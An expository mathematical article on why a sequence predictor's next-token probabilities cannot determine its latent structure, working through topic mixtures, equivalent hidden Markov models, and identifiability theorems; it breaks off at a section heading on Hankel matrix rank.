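# Non-identifiability of latent structure from a sequence predictor's conditional distributions

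## What a latent structure is, and what a predictor's probabilities determine

A sequence predictor takes a string of symbols and returns a probability for each symbol that could come next. Large language models are sequence predictors whose symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They produce text by drawing one token after another from the probabilities they compute. Researchers often describe such systems using quantities that don't appear in the text, such as the topic of a document or the position in a game. Statisticians call these unobserved quantities latent variables. Quite different sets of latent variables can imply exactly the same probability for every possible text, in which case we can't tell them apart from the predictor's outputs, however many we observe. This is called non-identifiability, and it arises even with documents three tokens long.

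### Next-token probabilities and sequence probabilities

Take documents of exactly three tokens, each either *a* or *b*. A predictor for them needs seven numbers: the probability of *a* at the start, after *a*, after *b*, and after each of *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. Let these be 1/2, 5/8, 3/8, 7/10, 1/2, 1/2 and 3/10. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of a whole document as the product of the next-token probabilities along it:

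P(x₁x₂x₃) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁x₂)

So *aaa* has probability 1/2 · 5/8 · 7/10 = 7/32, and *aba* has probability 1/2 · 3/8 · 1/2 = 3/32. Of the eight documents, *aaa* and *bbb* each have probability 7/32, and the other six each have probability 3/32.

The calculation can also be reversed, so the two tables carry the same information. The probability of *aa* as an opening is the sum for *aaa* and *aab*, which is 10/32. Dividing the 7/32 for *aaa* by 10/32 gives the 7/10 that the predictor assigned to *a* after *aa*. The eight probabilities must add up to one, so only seven are free, the same number as before.

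The argument does not depend on sequences having length three. If documents vary in length, an end-of-document marker can be treated as another token. For sequences that never end, the probabilities of all finite strings still determine a single probability law over the infinite sequences. Riechers and Elliott (2025) point out in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models of classical stochastic processes* that conditional probabilities together with a prior fully describe a process, whatever mechanism generates it. "Predictive law" will mean the probabilities of all token sequences or, equivalently, the next-token probabilities after every history of positive probability. The history must have positive probability because calculating next-token probabilities from sequence probabilities requires dividing by the probability of the history. The law therefore does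 not determine next-token probabilities after a history that never occurs.

### Latent structures, presentations and identifiability

A latent structure is a set of unobserved variables, with their probabilities, that yields a given predictive law when one sums over the variables' possible values. In one latent structure for the law above, each document has one of two topics, with equal probability. Given the topic, the tokens are independent, and each is *a* with probability 3/4 under the "mostly-*a*" topic and 1/4 under the "mostly-*b*" topic. Then *aaa* has probability 1/2 · 27/64 + 1/2 · 1/64 = 7/32, which matches the law, and the probabilities of the other seven documents also match.

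Another structure has three topics: "all-*a*", "even" (each token a fair coin toss) and "all-*b*", with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. The probability of *aaa* is 1/8 + 3/4 · 1/8, which is again 7/32. The two structures differ in how many topics they have and what those topics are like, but they assign the same probability to every three-token document. Their probabilities would differ for a fourth token. After *aaa*, the probability of another *a* is 41/56 (about 0.73) under the two-topic structure and 11/14 (about 0.79) under the three-topic structure.

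Both are mixtures with a document latent, an unobserved variable that takes one value per document and fixes the distribution of all its tokens. The probability distribution over its values is the mixing measure. The other family that matters here is the hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from token to token by fixed probabilities and each token depends on the current state or on the transition out of it. Aguirre (2018), in *Finitary Process Evolution I*, writes such a model as one matrix per token. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability of emitting x and moving to state j, starting from state i. With a row vector ν for the starting probabilities and a column **1** of ones, the sum over all hidden paths becomes a product:

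P(x₁x₂…x_L) = ν · T(x₁) · T(x₂) ⋯ T(x_L) · **1**

A presentation of a given law is any model that generates it. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) states that a presentation must describe all of a process's possible sequences, with their probabilities, and nothing else. Riechers and Elliott say that any observable behaviour has infinitely many presentations, and the ones they compare include models whose memory is a quantum system but whose output is an ordinary string of symbols.

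Identifiability is the question of whether a law determines its latent structure, and its standard definitions come from statistics. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) suppose that the distribution of the observable variables is known exactly, and ask whether it determines the parameters. Collecting more data therefore cannot make a non-identifiable model identifiable. Strict identifiability requires that different parameter values always give different distributions. Almost no model with discrete hidden classes meets this requirement, because its r classes can be renamed in r! ways without changing anything observable. Statisticians call this label swapping and usually allow it, so "identifiable" usually means identifiable up to renaming.

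Generic identifiability is weaker still. It allows failures on a set of measure zero in the parameter space, such as a line in a plane. In the two-topic mixture, for nearly all parameter values, the law of three-token documents determines the two token probabilities and the topic weight, up to swapping the names. But if both topics have the same token probability, the documents look like tosses of a single coin and the weight could be anything. Allman and colleagues proved generic identifiability for a much larger family of this type, mixtures over many two-valued variables with a fixed number of classes. Researchers had used these models for decades, for example to classify bacteria, knowing that strict identifiability fails. Comparable results exist for hidden Markov models. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses* (2025) derives strict identifiability up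 to label swapping from a list of conditions, and generic identifiability from only part of that list. Generic identifiability is reassuring only if nothing pushes the parameters towards the exceptional values, as a symmetry in the source or a designer's choice might.

A model's parameters can be non-identifiable even when there are fewer of them than the space of observable distributions has dimensions. Allman and colleagues cite an example from Goodman, a model with three hidden classes and four two-valued observations. It has 14 parameters, and the observable distributions form a 15-dimensional space, but the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions. Infinitely many parameter settings therefore typically produce the same distribution.

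Every such result also depends on the class of models assumed. The three-token law determines the topics if we already know that there are two. With three topics, the model has five free parameters (three token probabilities and two weights), but the law gives only three independent numbers. The results of Allman and colleagues also assume that the number of classes is known.

### Two structures that fit every predictive law

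If one places no limit on the class, a latent structure always exists, and two recipes produce one from any predictive law whatever.

The first recipe takes the whole history, the string of tokens so far, as the hidden state. From state h, the model emits token x with the probability that the predictor assigns to x after h, then moves to the longer string hx. By the chain rule, the product of these probabilities is the right probability for every sequence. For the three-token example, seven histories and an end state are enough. Sequences of unlimited length require infinitely many states, which the definition of a hidden Markov model allows. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, considers the same construction for an agent that must summarise its past observations, rewards and actions, and calls the complete history "always sufficient but not very useful" as a state. He objects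 that an agent can't learn from complete histories, because it can estimate what follows a state only if states repeat. Merging histories that have the same future probabilities can reduce the number of states. Aguirre uses this to show that every stationary process (one whose statistics do not shift over time) has a hidden Markov presentation, though in the generic case it still has infinitely many states.

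The other recipe draws a complete document from the predictive law, takes that document as the latent, and then emits its tokens one by one. In the example, the latent has eight possible values, each with probability 7/32 or 3/32 as above. The latent determines every token, so the tokens are trivially independent given the latent.

This second recipe appears in the proof of a known theorem in the philosophy of science. In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, Suppes and Zanotti (1981) asked when a common cause can account for correlated events, as a disease accounts for fever and headache occurring together. They required the correlation to vanish when the cause is held fixed. They proved that, for any finite collection of two-valued variables, a hidden variable meeting this requirement exists if and only if the collection has a joint probability distribution. Their proof uses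 the whole-document recipe, assigning a separate value of the hidden variable to each possible combination of outcomes. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, by Suppes, de Barros and Oas, states the theorem for arbitrary finite or continuous variables.

The condition can fail in quantum mechanics, which both papers are concerned with, because some sets of measurement results have no joint distribution. A sequence predictor always meets the condition, because the chain rule gives a joint distribution over the tokens, so the hidden variable always exists. Suppes and Zanotti wrote that the variable's "artificial character" severely limits its scientific interest. Suppes and colleagues call the construction purely mathematical, without physical content of its own.

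It follows that some latent structure fits every predictor, so saying that one fits a particular predictor gives no information about it. Restricting the structure makes the claim informative, and a modest restriction can be enough. Suppes and colleagues give an example with two two-valued variables that can be exchanged without changing their joint distribution. A hidden variable that makes the two independent, and gives both the same expectation conditional on its value, exists only if their correlation is not negative. For documents, the same-expectation requirement means that a topic uses the same token probabilities at both positions. This rules out topic mixtures for a source that emits only *ab* and *ba*, each half the time, although the whole-document latent fits that source with two values. A topic that produces *a* with probability p and *b* otherwise gives two different tokens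 with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, so no mixture of such topics can match a source whose two tokens always differ. The probabilities could therefore refute the claim that documents come from a mixture of topics in this narrower sense. For infinite sequences, de Finetti's theorem gives the condition under which the claim holds. Limiting the number of hidden states similarly makes claims about hidden Markov models refutable.

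### Source, behaviour and mechanism

Suppose a network reproduces the three-token law exactly, and someone says it has learned the two topics. This could be a claim about the source of the documents, the network's behaviour, or how the network computes. People often conflate these claims, but each needs different evidence.

As a claim about the source, the two-topic description means that whatever produced the documents picked one of two topics and then drew tokens. The law cannot establish this, because the three-topic source would have produced the same law. A trained network also only approximates the law of its source, whereas identifiability theorems assume the law is known exactly. One can decline to ask about the source, as Aguirre does for physical systems that researchers observe through discrete measurements. He treats the observable process, rather than the supposed underlying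 system, as the scientifically relevant object. Anyone who does want to learn about the source needs to know which features all presentations of a law share, and what further assumptions would single one out.

The word "source" can also be ambiguous when the sequences record an agent acting in an environment. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model of how observations depend on actions, a model of how actions depend on observations, and a model of the combined record. In their example, the environment holds a hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a fair coin toss, another holds it fixed, and after each action the agent receives a noisy reading. Predicting the readings under any course of action requires infinitely many distinct states of belief about the bit, because runs of holding can be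 arbitrarily long. But the agent follows a controller that never holds more than twice before it resets, so only finitely many of those beliefs arise, and a finite model predicts the combined record perfectly. A predictor trained on such records could be flawless without representing what the environment would do under a longer hold, because histories with longer holds have probability zero and the predictive law does not cover them.

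As a claim about behaviour, the remark means that the network's outputs are those of an ideal reasoner who knows the two-topic structure, updates a belief about the topic by Bayes' rule after each token, and averages the topics' predictions accordingly. This is true. It is true of any predictor with this law, because the laws of probability make the two calculations agree. For the same reason it is equally true that the network behaves as if it were inferring one of three topics:

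| Tokens so far | Probability that the next token is *a* | Two topics: belief in mostly-*a* | Three topics: belief in all-*a*, even, all-*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 |
| *a* | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 |
| *b* | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 |
| *aa* | 7/10 | 9/10 | 2/5, 3/5, 0 |
| *ab* or *ba* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| *bb* | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0, 3/5, 2/5 |

After *ab*, the reasoner with two topics is completely undecided between them, while the reasoner with three is certain of its topic. Both give *a* a probability of one half. An as-if description therefore combines the predictive law with a structure that the describer has chosen. It can still be useful, especially if it continues to hold on inputs that were not used to develop it. How far behaviour can support such descriptions, and over what range of inputs, is a separate question.

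As a claim about mechanism, the remark means that the network contains a quantity that tracks the topic and uses it to compute its output. The predictive law doesn't determine whether this is true either. A lookup table with seven entries and a program that counts the *a*'s and *b*'s both have the right law, and neither needs to store a belief about topics. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say it has a model of the game. They reserve "world model" for an internal state from which some simple function, such as a linear one, recovers a simplified description of the world.

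The function has to be simple because allowing any function would make the claim empty, just as allowing any latent structure does. One could pick a function of the internal state at random, define the "feature of the world" as whatever it computes, and declare the feature found. Li and colleagues note that finding a very complicated function would mainly show that the input data contained the information and that the network had not destroyed it. Even if a simple function recovers the topic, the rest of the network may not use that information. To find out, a researcher has to change the internal state and see whether the output changes to match.

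## Different hidden Markov models that generate the same sequences

The two-topic and three-topic structures for three-token documents give different probabilities for a fourth token, so longer documents would distinguish them. Hidden Markov models, however, can assign the same probabilities to sequences of every length and still have different hidden states. This can happen with only two states and two symbols.

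### A continuum of models for one binary chain

Consider a source that emits 0s and 1s. Its first symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after that it repeats its last symbol with probability 0.7. Only the last symbol matters, so a single matrix holds all the next-symbol probabilities. Its rows stand for the last symbol (0, then 1), its columns for the next symbol, and a semicolon separates the rows:

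P = [0.7  0.3; 0.3  0.7]

Now suppose that a hidden state, A or B, stands between each symbol and the next. After emitting a symbol, the source enters A with probability u₀ if the symbol was 0 and u₁ if it was 1, and otherwise it enters B. State A then emits 0 with probability a, and state B emits 0 with probability b. Two matrices describe these steps, one leading from the last symbol to the state and the other from the state to the next symbol:

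U = [u₀  1−u₀; u₁  1−u₁]  and  V = [a  1−a; b  1−b]

Summing over the two states amounts to multiplying the matrices, so the model makes the right predictions exactly when UV = P. The first column of this equation says that

u₀a + (1−u₀)b = 0.7

u₁a + (1−u₁)b = 0.3

and the second column follows because every row adds up to one. There are two equations for four unknowns, so we can choose a and b freely and solve for the rest:

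u₀ = (0.7 − b)/(a − b)  and  u₁ = (0.3 − b)/(a − b)

Let A be the state that is more likely to emit 0, so that a > b. (They can't be equal, because then the last symbol would make no difference to the next.) Then u₀ and u₁ both lie between 0 and 1 if and only if a is at least 0.7 and b is at most 0.3. Every point in this square gives a different model of the same source. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) carry out the factorization for general binary Markov chains in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*. The valid pairs always fill a rectangle and, apart from swapping the names of the states, they give all the two-state models of the chain.

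Four of the models for the 0.7 chain appear below. The belief in A is the probability that the source is in state A, given the symbols so far.

| a, b | Belief in A after a 0 | Belief in A after a 1 | Probability of another 0 after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 · 0.7 + 0 · 0.3 = 0.7 |
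| 1, 0.3 | 4/7 | 0 | 4/7 · 1 + 3/7 · 0.3 = 0.7 |

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the state is the last symbol, so the past sequence determines it. With a = 1 and b = 0, the state is the next symbol, which the source has already chosen but not yet emitted, and it can be predicted from the past only with probability 0.7. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the state is neither the last symbol nor the next one. In all three models the hidden state repeats with probability 0.7 from one step to the next, so they differ only in how states and symbols are connected. The model with a = 1 and b = 0.3 is in B 5/7 of the time, although 0s and 1s are equally common. Across the whole square of values for a and b, the probability of being in A after a 0 ranges from 4/7 to 1. The models also differ in the entropy of their states, a measure of how much memory they need.

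The law doesn't determine the number of states either. Ruebeck and colleagues describe a three-state model, due to Löhr, that generates the same chain. One state always emits 0, another always emits 1, and the third emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, the model is in the first state with probability 0.4 and in the third with probability 0.6, so it emits another 0 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

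Two N-state models that give the same probabilities to all strings of length 2N − 1 give the same probabilities to strings of every length. Each model can be run by updating N numbers, the joint probabilities of the string so far with each current state. Together the two models have a list of 2N numbers, and the difference between their probabilities for the string is a fixed linear function of that list. As strings get longer, their lists span a space whose dimension starts at one and can't exceed 2N. Once an extra symbol fails to enlarge this space, no later symbol can, so the space stops growing by length 2N − 1. If the difference is zero for all strings up to that length, it is therefore zero for all strings. For the three-state model and any model in the square, comparing strings of five symbols is enough.

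### How to turn one model into another

The square is one case of a general construction. By the formula for hidden Markov models above, the probability of a sequence is the matrix product ν · T(x₁) · T(x₂) ⋯ T(x_L) · **1**. If S is an invertible matrix whose rows each add up to one, then replacing every T(x) with S · T(x) · S⁻¹ and ν with ν · S⁻¹ doesn't change the probability of any sequence, because each S⁻¹ cancels with the S that follows it and the last S⁻¹ leaves **1** unchanged. The new ν and T(x) describe a hidden Markov model as long as none of their entries is negative.

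Vanluyten, Willems and De Moor (2008), in *Equivalence of state representations for hidden Markov models*, prove the converse that every equivalent model of the same size arises in this way, provided that no set of smaller matrices, even with negative entries allowed, gives the same probabilities. The rank of the Hankel matrix, the table of probabilities for each past followed by each future, determines whether such a set exists. *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (2018) gives a similar criterion that also applies to models of different sizes. It requires an invertible map between the spaces that the two models' vectors span.

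For a model with d states, S has d² entries and d constraints on its row sums, which leaves d² − d free numbers. That is two for two states, matching the two dimensions of the square, and 90 for ten states. If all the probabilities in a model are positive, they stay positive under any S close enough to the identity matrix, so every such S gives an equivalent model.

This count is for edge-emitting models, in which the current state determines the joint probabilities of the symbol and the next state. The models in the square are of this type. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, for example, the next state is A with probability 0.75 if the source has just emitted a 0, and 0.25 if it has just emitted a 1. In a state-emitting model, the symbol and the next state are independent given the current state. Vanluyten and colleagues note that the two types can generate the same processes, but that an edge-emitting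 model never needs more states than a state-emitting one and sometimes needs fewer. Which type is used greatly affects identifiability.

### States that show the same symbol

The earliest work on the problem studied models in which each hidden state always emits the same symbol, though several states may share a symbol. Any hidden Markov model can be put in this form. *Universal Polarization for Processes with Memory* (2018) shows how to convert state-emitting models by treating each pair of a state and a symbol it can emit as a new state. For example, two states that each emit 0 or 1 at random become four states, two that always emit 0 and two that always emit 1.

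Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, studied this four-state case. States 1 and 2 show 0, and states 3 and 4 show 1. They assumed that states 1 and 2 have different probabilities of being followed by a 0, and likewise states 3 and 4. Write p(s) for the probability of a string s. They proved that eight of these probabilities determine the whole law:

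p(0), p(00), p(000), p(010), p(0000), p(0010), p(0100) and p(0110)

This holds under a condition, which they number (1):

p(00)² ≠ p(0) · p(000)  and  p(01)² ≠ p(1) · p(010)

The proof rests on a recurrence. Suppose that a string ends in the symbol ε. The chain must then be in one of the two states that show ε, so everything the string implies about the future depends on two numbers, its joint probabilities with those two states. The probabilities p(sε), p(sε0) and p(sεδ0), where δ is either symbol, are all linear functions of these two numbers. Three linear functions of two numbers can't be independent, and the assumption about what follows each state ensures that the first two are. The third is therefore a combination of them:

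p(sεδ0) = c · p(sε0) + d · p(sε)

The coefficients c and d depend on ε and δ but not on s. There are four choices of ε and δ, which makes eight coefficients. Short strings determine them. For ε = δ = 0, taking s to be first the empty string and then 0 gives

p(000) = c · p(00) + d · p(0)

p(0000) = c · p(000) + d · p(00)

These equations have a unique solution exactly when p(00)² differs from p(0) · p(000), which is the first half of condition (1). The second half is the corresponding condition for ε = 1. Once the coefficients are known, the recurrence gives the probability of every longer string that ends in 0, and the rest follow by subtraction.

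Dividing through shows that condition (1) requires the probability of a 0 to be different after 00 than after 0 alone, and different after 01 than after 1 alone, so the symbol before last must affect the probability of the next one. It has no effect in the 0.7 chain from the opening example, where p(00)² and p(0) · p(000) are both 0.1225. Condition (1) therefore excludes that chain, and one cannot use Blackwell and Koopmans's result to count its free parameters.

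A four-state chain has twelve free transition probabilities, three in each row of its matrix. If eight numbers fix the law, the law can't fix all twelve. Here are two chains with the same law:

| Current state | Symbol shown | First chain: probability of moving to 1, 2, 3, 4 | Second chain: probability of moving to 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 |
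| 2 | 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 |

When both chains start from their long-run distributions, a 0 has probability 0.492 after a 0 and 0.519 after 00 in each, so the first half of condition (1) holds. The second half also holds, because a 0 has probability 0.440 after a 1 and 0.445 after 01 in each. But someone who fitted the first chain would report that state 2 leads to another 0 with probability 0.4, while someone who fitted the second would report 0.2. The belief in state 1 after a single 0 also differs, at 0.46 in the first chain and 0.73 in the second.

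The second matrix is X⁻¹MX, where M is the first matrix and X mixes only states that show the same symbol. X has the block [1  0; ½  ½] for states 1 and 2 and leaves states 3 and 4 unchanged. Replacing the second row of the block with t and 1 − t, for any t between 0 and ½, gives another valid chain with the same distribution over symbol sequences.

The same pattern holds for larger chains. For each symbol ε, let n(ε) be the size of the largest invertible matrix that one can build from the probabilities p(sεt), with a different past s for each row and a different future t for each column. It measures how many independent features of the past before an ε matter for the future after it. The sum of the n(ε) over all symbols never exceeds the number of states N. Allman and colleagues trace the study of regular models, those in which nothing is redundant in this sense, to Gilbert. When the sum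 equals N, every N-state chain with the same law has a transition matrix of the form

M = X⁻¹AX

where A can be computed from the law, and X, as before, mixes only states that share a symbol. The nonzero blocks of X contain Σn(ε)² entries, and the requirement that M be a transition matrix with the right law places N constraints on them. This leaves Σn(ε)² − N parameters that the law doesn't identify, and at most N² − Σn(ε)² that it does. With four states and two per symbol, the numbers are 8 − 4 = 4 and 16 − 8 = 8.

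The split depends on how many states share each symbol. If every state has its own symbol, each n(ε) is 1 and all the transition probabilities are identifiable, because the sequence shows the states directly. A regular chain of 100 states has 9,900 free transition probabilities. If the states are spread evenly over ten symbols, 900 of these are unidentifiable; with two symbols, 4,900 are. Strings longer than 2(N − D + 1) give no further information about an N-state chain with D symbols, because the probabilities of strings up to that length already determine the distribution of the whole sequence. For each N and D, some chain needs the full length. For four states and two symbols the bound is six, although strings of length four are enough under condition (1).

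### What can be learned about states that look alike

States with identical emission distributions occur in practice. Weiss and Nadler (2015), in *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States*, call them aliased and give ion channels as an example. An ion channel is a pore in a cell membrane that conducts current when open. Biologists assume a channel has several open and several closed states, but they measure only the current, and they use the fitted model to infer how the channel works. A robot whose sensors can't distinguish two places faces the same difficulty.

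Weiss and Nadler study models in which exactly two states are aliased. If both lead to each of the other states with the same probabilities, they can be merged to give a smaller equivalent model. If the model starts from its long-run distribution, they can also be merged when every other state that leads to them does so in the same ratio as the time the model spends in each in the long run. If neither condition holds, every equivalent model of the smallest size comes from mixing the two aliased states, as X does above. Two numbers describe the mixing, and the values that avoid negative probabilities form a connected region. If all the transition probabilities are positive, this region contains infinitely many models.

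The region can also shrink to a single point, which makes the model identifiable. By their result, this happens, for example, when each of the two aliased states can be reached from some unaliased state that never leads to the other, and each leads to some unaliased state that the other never leads to. Any mixing of the two states, other than swapping their names, then makes one of these zero probabilities negative. Knowing that certain transitions are impossible can therefore identify states that no measurement distinguishes directly. For an ion channel, this knowledge would have to come from chemistry or physics, because models with and without the forbidden transitions can fit the recordings equally well.

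### Why three views identify a hidden state

Despite all this, there are theorems according to which hidden Markov models are generally identifiable. Allman and colleagues derive theirs from a result of Kruskal's about three-way tables. Suppose that a hidden variable takes r values, each with positive probability, and that three observed variables are independent once its value is given. The observed variables are then three "views" of the hidden one, and their joint distribution is

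P(u, v, w) = Σᵢ πᵢ · fᵢ(u) · gᵢ(v) · hᵢ(w)

where πᵢ is the probability of the i-th hidden value and fᵢ, gᵢ and hᵢ are the distributions of the three views given that value. For each view, put these distributions into a matrix with one row per hidden value. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number I such that every selection of I rows is linearly independent. Kruskal's theorem says that if

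I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then the joint distribution determines every πᵢ, fᵢ, gᵢ and hᵢ, up to the r! ways of ordering the hidden values. When r is 2, all three ranks must be 2, which means that the two hidden values have to give different distributions in every view.

Two views of a hidden state are not enough to identify the model. In the 0.7 chain, the last symbol and the next symbol are two views of the state between them, and the matrix relating them is a product, UV. For any invertible R, (UR)(R⁻¹V) = UV. Allman and colleagues cite a proof that two views of a two-valued variable leave a two-parameter continuum of solutions, which matches what we found.

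A short calculation shows what the third view adds. Assume that the first and third views have r possible values each. Let J be the matrix of their joint probabilities, and let Jₓ be the same matrix restricted to cases where the middle view is x. Then J = FG and Jₓ = FDₓG. Here the columns of F are the distributions of the first view given each hidden value, G combines the weights πᵢ with the distributions of the third view, and Dₓ is a diagonal matrix containing the probability of x given each hidden value. If F and G are invertible,

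Jₓ · J⁻¹ = F · Dₓ · F⁻¹

The left side contains only observable probabilities. Its eigenvalues are the probabilities of x given each hidden value, and its eigenvectors are the columns of F. An eigenvector whose eigenvalue differs from all the others is unique up to scale, and the scale is fixed because probabilities sum to one. Only the order of the hidden values is undetermined.

State-emitting models have the three views that this requires. Given the current state, the past symbols, the current symbol and the future symbols are independent of one another. As an example, take a model with two states that stays in its current state with probability 0.8. State A emits 0 with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.1. From the probabilities of three consecutive symbols, we get

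J = [0.3076  0.1924; 0.1924  0.3076]  and  J₀ = [0.2498  0.0962; 0.0962  0.0578]

and J₀ · J⁻¹ is approximately [1.013  −0.321; 0.321  −0.013]. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.9 and 0.1, the correct emission probabilities. The eigenvector for 0.9 is (0.74, 0.26), so the symbol before state A is 0 with probability 0.74. If q is the probability that the state before A was also A, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.74, which gives q = 0.8. Because this chain behaves in the same way forwards and backwards, q is also the probability of staying in A.

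The same calculation for the 0.7 chain gives eigenvalues of 1 and 0. It therefore picks out the model in the square with a = 1 and b = 0, in which the state is the next symbol. All the other models are edge-emitting, meaning that the symbol affects the next state even when the current state is given, so the current and future symbols are not separate views. We ruled these models out by assuming that a state's symbol has no influence on the next state, although the data contain no evidence against them. This assumption would be strange for written text, because a writer's choice of word usually changes what they write next.

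### The conditions for recovering a hidden Markov model

Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove that the distribution of three consecutive observations determines a state-emitting model, up to the names of its states. They assume that the number of states is known, the transition matrix has full rank, and the states' emission distributions are linearly independent. The emission distributions can otherwise have any shape. The proof treats the middle state as the hidden variable and the three observations as its views. Full rank and linear independence ensure that, for each outer view, the distributions given the different middle states are linearly independent.

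Linear independence is impossible if there are more states than symbols, because three distributions over two symbols, for instance, are always dependent. Allman and colleagues get around this by using blocks of symbols. They take the k symbols before the current one as one view, the current symbol as another, and the k symbols after it as the third. Typically, each outer block then has Kruskal rank r, if k is large enough, and the middle symbol has rank at least 2, so the total reaches the required 2r + 2. With κ symbols, "large enough" means that

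(k + κ − 1 choose κ − 1) ≥ r

The left side is the number of possible blocks of k symbols, ignoring order. For ten states and a vocabulary of two symbols, k must be 9, so the theorem requires 19 consecutive symbols. Three consecutive symbols (k = 1) suffice whenever the number of states is no larger than the vocabulary, as with ten states and ten symbols.

This result is only generic. The blocks fall short of full rank when certain polynomials in the model's parameters are all zero. Allman and colleagues find one choice of parameters at which the polynomials are not all zero, so they can all be zero only on a set of measure zero. Petrie had shown generic identifiability almost forty years earlier, under conditions that, as Allman and colleagues summarise them, include that every state can emit every symbol.

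Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, replace linear independence with the weaker requirement that no two states have the same emission distribution. They still require a transition matrix of full rank and a hidden chain that settles into a single long-run distribution from any start. If a chain with K states begins in its long-run distribution, the joint distribution of 2K + 1 consecutive observations is then enough to identify the model. Their example is a model of financial markets with states of low, medium and high volatility, where the medium state's return distribution may be a mixture of the other two. In that case the three distributions are distinct but linearly dependent, so the theorem of Gassiat and colleagues does not apply.

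The full-rank condition can't be dropped. A model that picks one of two states at every step by tossing a fair coin has a transition matrix with two identical rows, and hence rank one. Its output is a sequence of fair coin tosses whether the states emit 0 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 or with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Alexandrovich and colleagues construct such examples for any number of states.

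### One law in three classes of models

The positive theorems don't conflict with the results on states that share a symbol, because such states have identical emission distributions. Identical distributions are linearly dependent, so they meet neither the condition in the theorem of Gassiat and colleagues nor the weaker condition of Alexandrovich and colleagues. In the eigenvalue calculation, the two states give the same eigenvalue for every symbol x, so the matrix has a plane of eigenvectors for that eigenvalue. Any two independent vectors in the plane form a basis for it, and the matrix X in the formula X⁻¹AX expresses this choice of basis.

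A single law can even fall under both kinds of theorem. Take again the model that stays in its state with probability 0.8 and emits 0 with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Its law is identifiable or not depending on the class of models in which we look for its source:

| Class of models | Free parameters | Left open by the law |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, state-emitting | 4 | 0 |
| Two states, edge-emitting | 6 | 2 |
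| Four states, two showing each symbol | 12 | 4 |

Pairing each state with the symbol it emits gives the four-state version. All of its transition probabilities are positive and condition (1) holds, so there are four independent ways to change it without affecting any sequence's probability. Most of the resulting chains no longer correspond to two states that emit at random, which is why the model looks identifiable within the two-state class.

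Whether a property is generic likewise depends on the class of models. Models with two aliased states have measure zero among all state-emitting models, so a generic theorem may ignore them. Weiss and Nadler note that, within the class of models with two aliased states, generic models are *non*-identifiable. The second result is the relevant one for an ion channel. In *Generic Identification of Binary-Valued Hidden Markov Processes*, Schönhuth (2011) proves generic identifiability for binary hidden Markov models that may start from any distribution over their states. He also notes that stationary models, which start from their long-run distribution, have measure zero among these. A generic theorem about all models could therefore, in principle, fail for every stationary one, so stationary models need a separate theorem.

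One published criterion fails on the four-state example. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (Tune, Nguyen and Roughan, 2013) gives a condition that it describes as necessary and sufficient for identifying a state-emitting model with q states. For each state, the paper forms a combined row, which is the product of the state's emission distribution and its row of transition probabilities. The condition is that the matrix of these combined rows has Kruskal rank q. Both four-state chains in the table above meet it, since their four combined rows are linearly independent. By the criterion, each chain should be the only one with its law, yet they share a law. The proof requires that no combination of two or more of these rows is itself such a product, and it wrongly treats this requirement as equivalent to having Kruskal rank q. States 1 and 2 have the same emission distribution,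 so adding their combined rows gives that distribution times the sum of their transition rows, which is again a product, even though all four combined rows are linearly independent.

Alexandrovich and colleagues show that the law determines the number of states among models that meet their conditions. Outside that class, larger models with the same law always exist, since we can split any state into two copies that behave identically. Choosing the smallest model does not always identify a single model. For the 0.7 chain, it eliminates Löhr's three-state model but leaves every model in the square, because they all have two states and no one-state model can generate the chain.

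## The smallest linear model of a process, and why it may not be a hidden Markov model

The 0.7 chain has no single smallest hidden Markov model, since every model in the square has two states. If we allow negative numbers in the matrices, however, the smallest model is unique up to a change of coordinates. A linear realization computes the probability of a string as a product

P(x₁x₂…x_L) = ν · A(x₁) · A(x₂) ⋯ A(x_L) · ω

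where ν is a row vector, A(x) is a square matrix for each symbol x, and ω is a column vector. The number of entries in ν is the dimension of the realization. A hidden Markov model with N states is a linear realization of dimension N in which no entry is negative and ω is a column of ones. In other linear realizations the individual entries need not be probabilities, although the product always is. Some authors call these models generalized hidden Markov models or quasi-realizations.

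### The rank of the Hankel matrix

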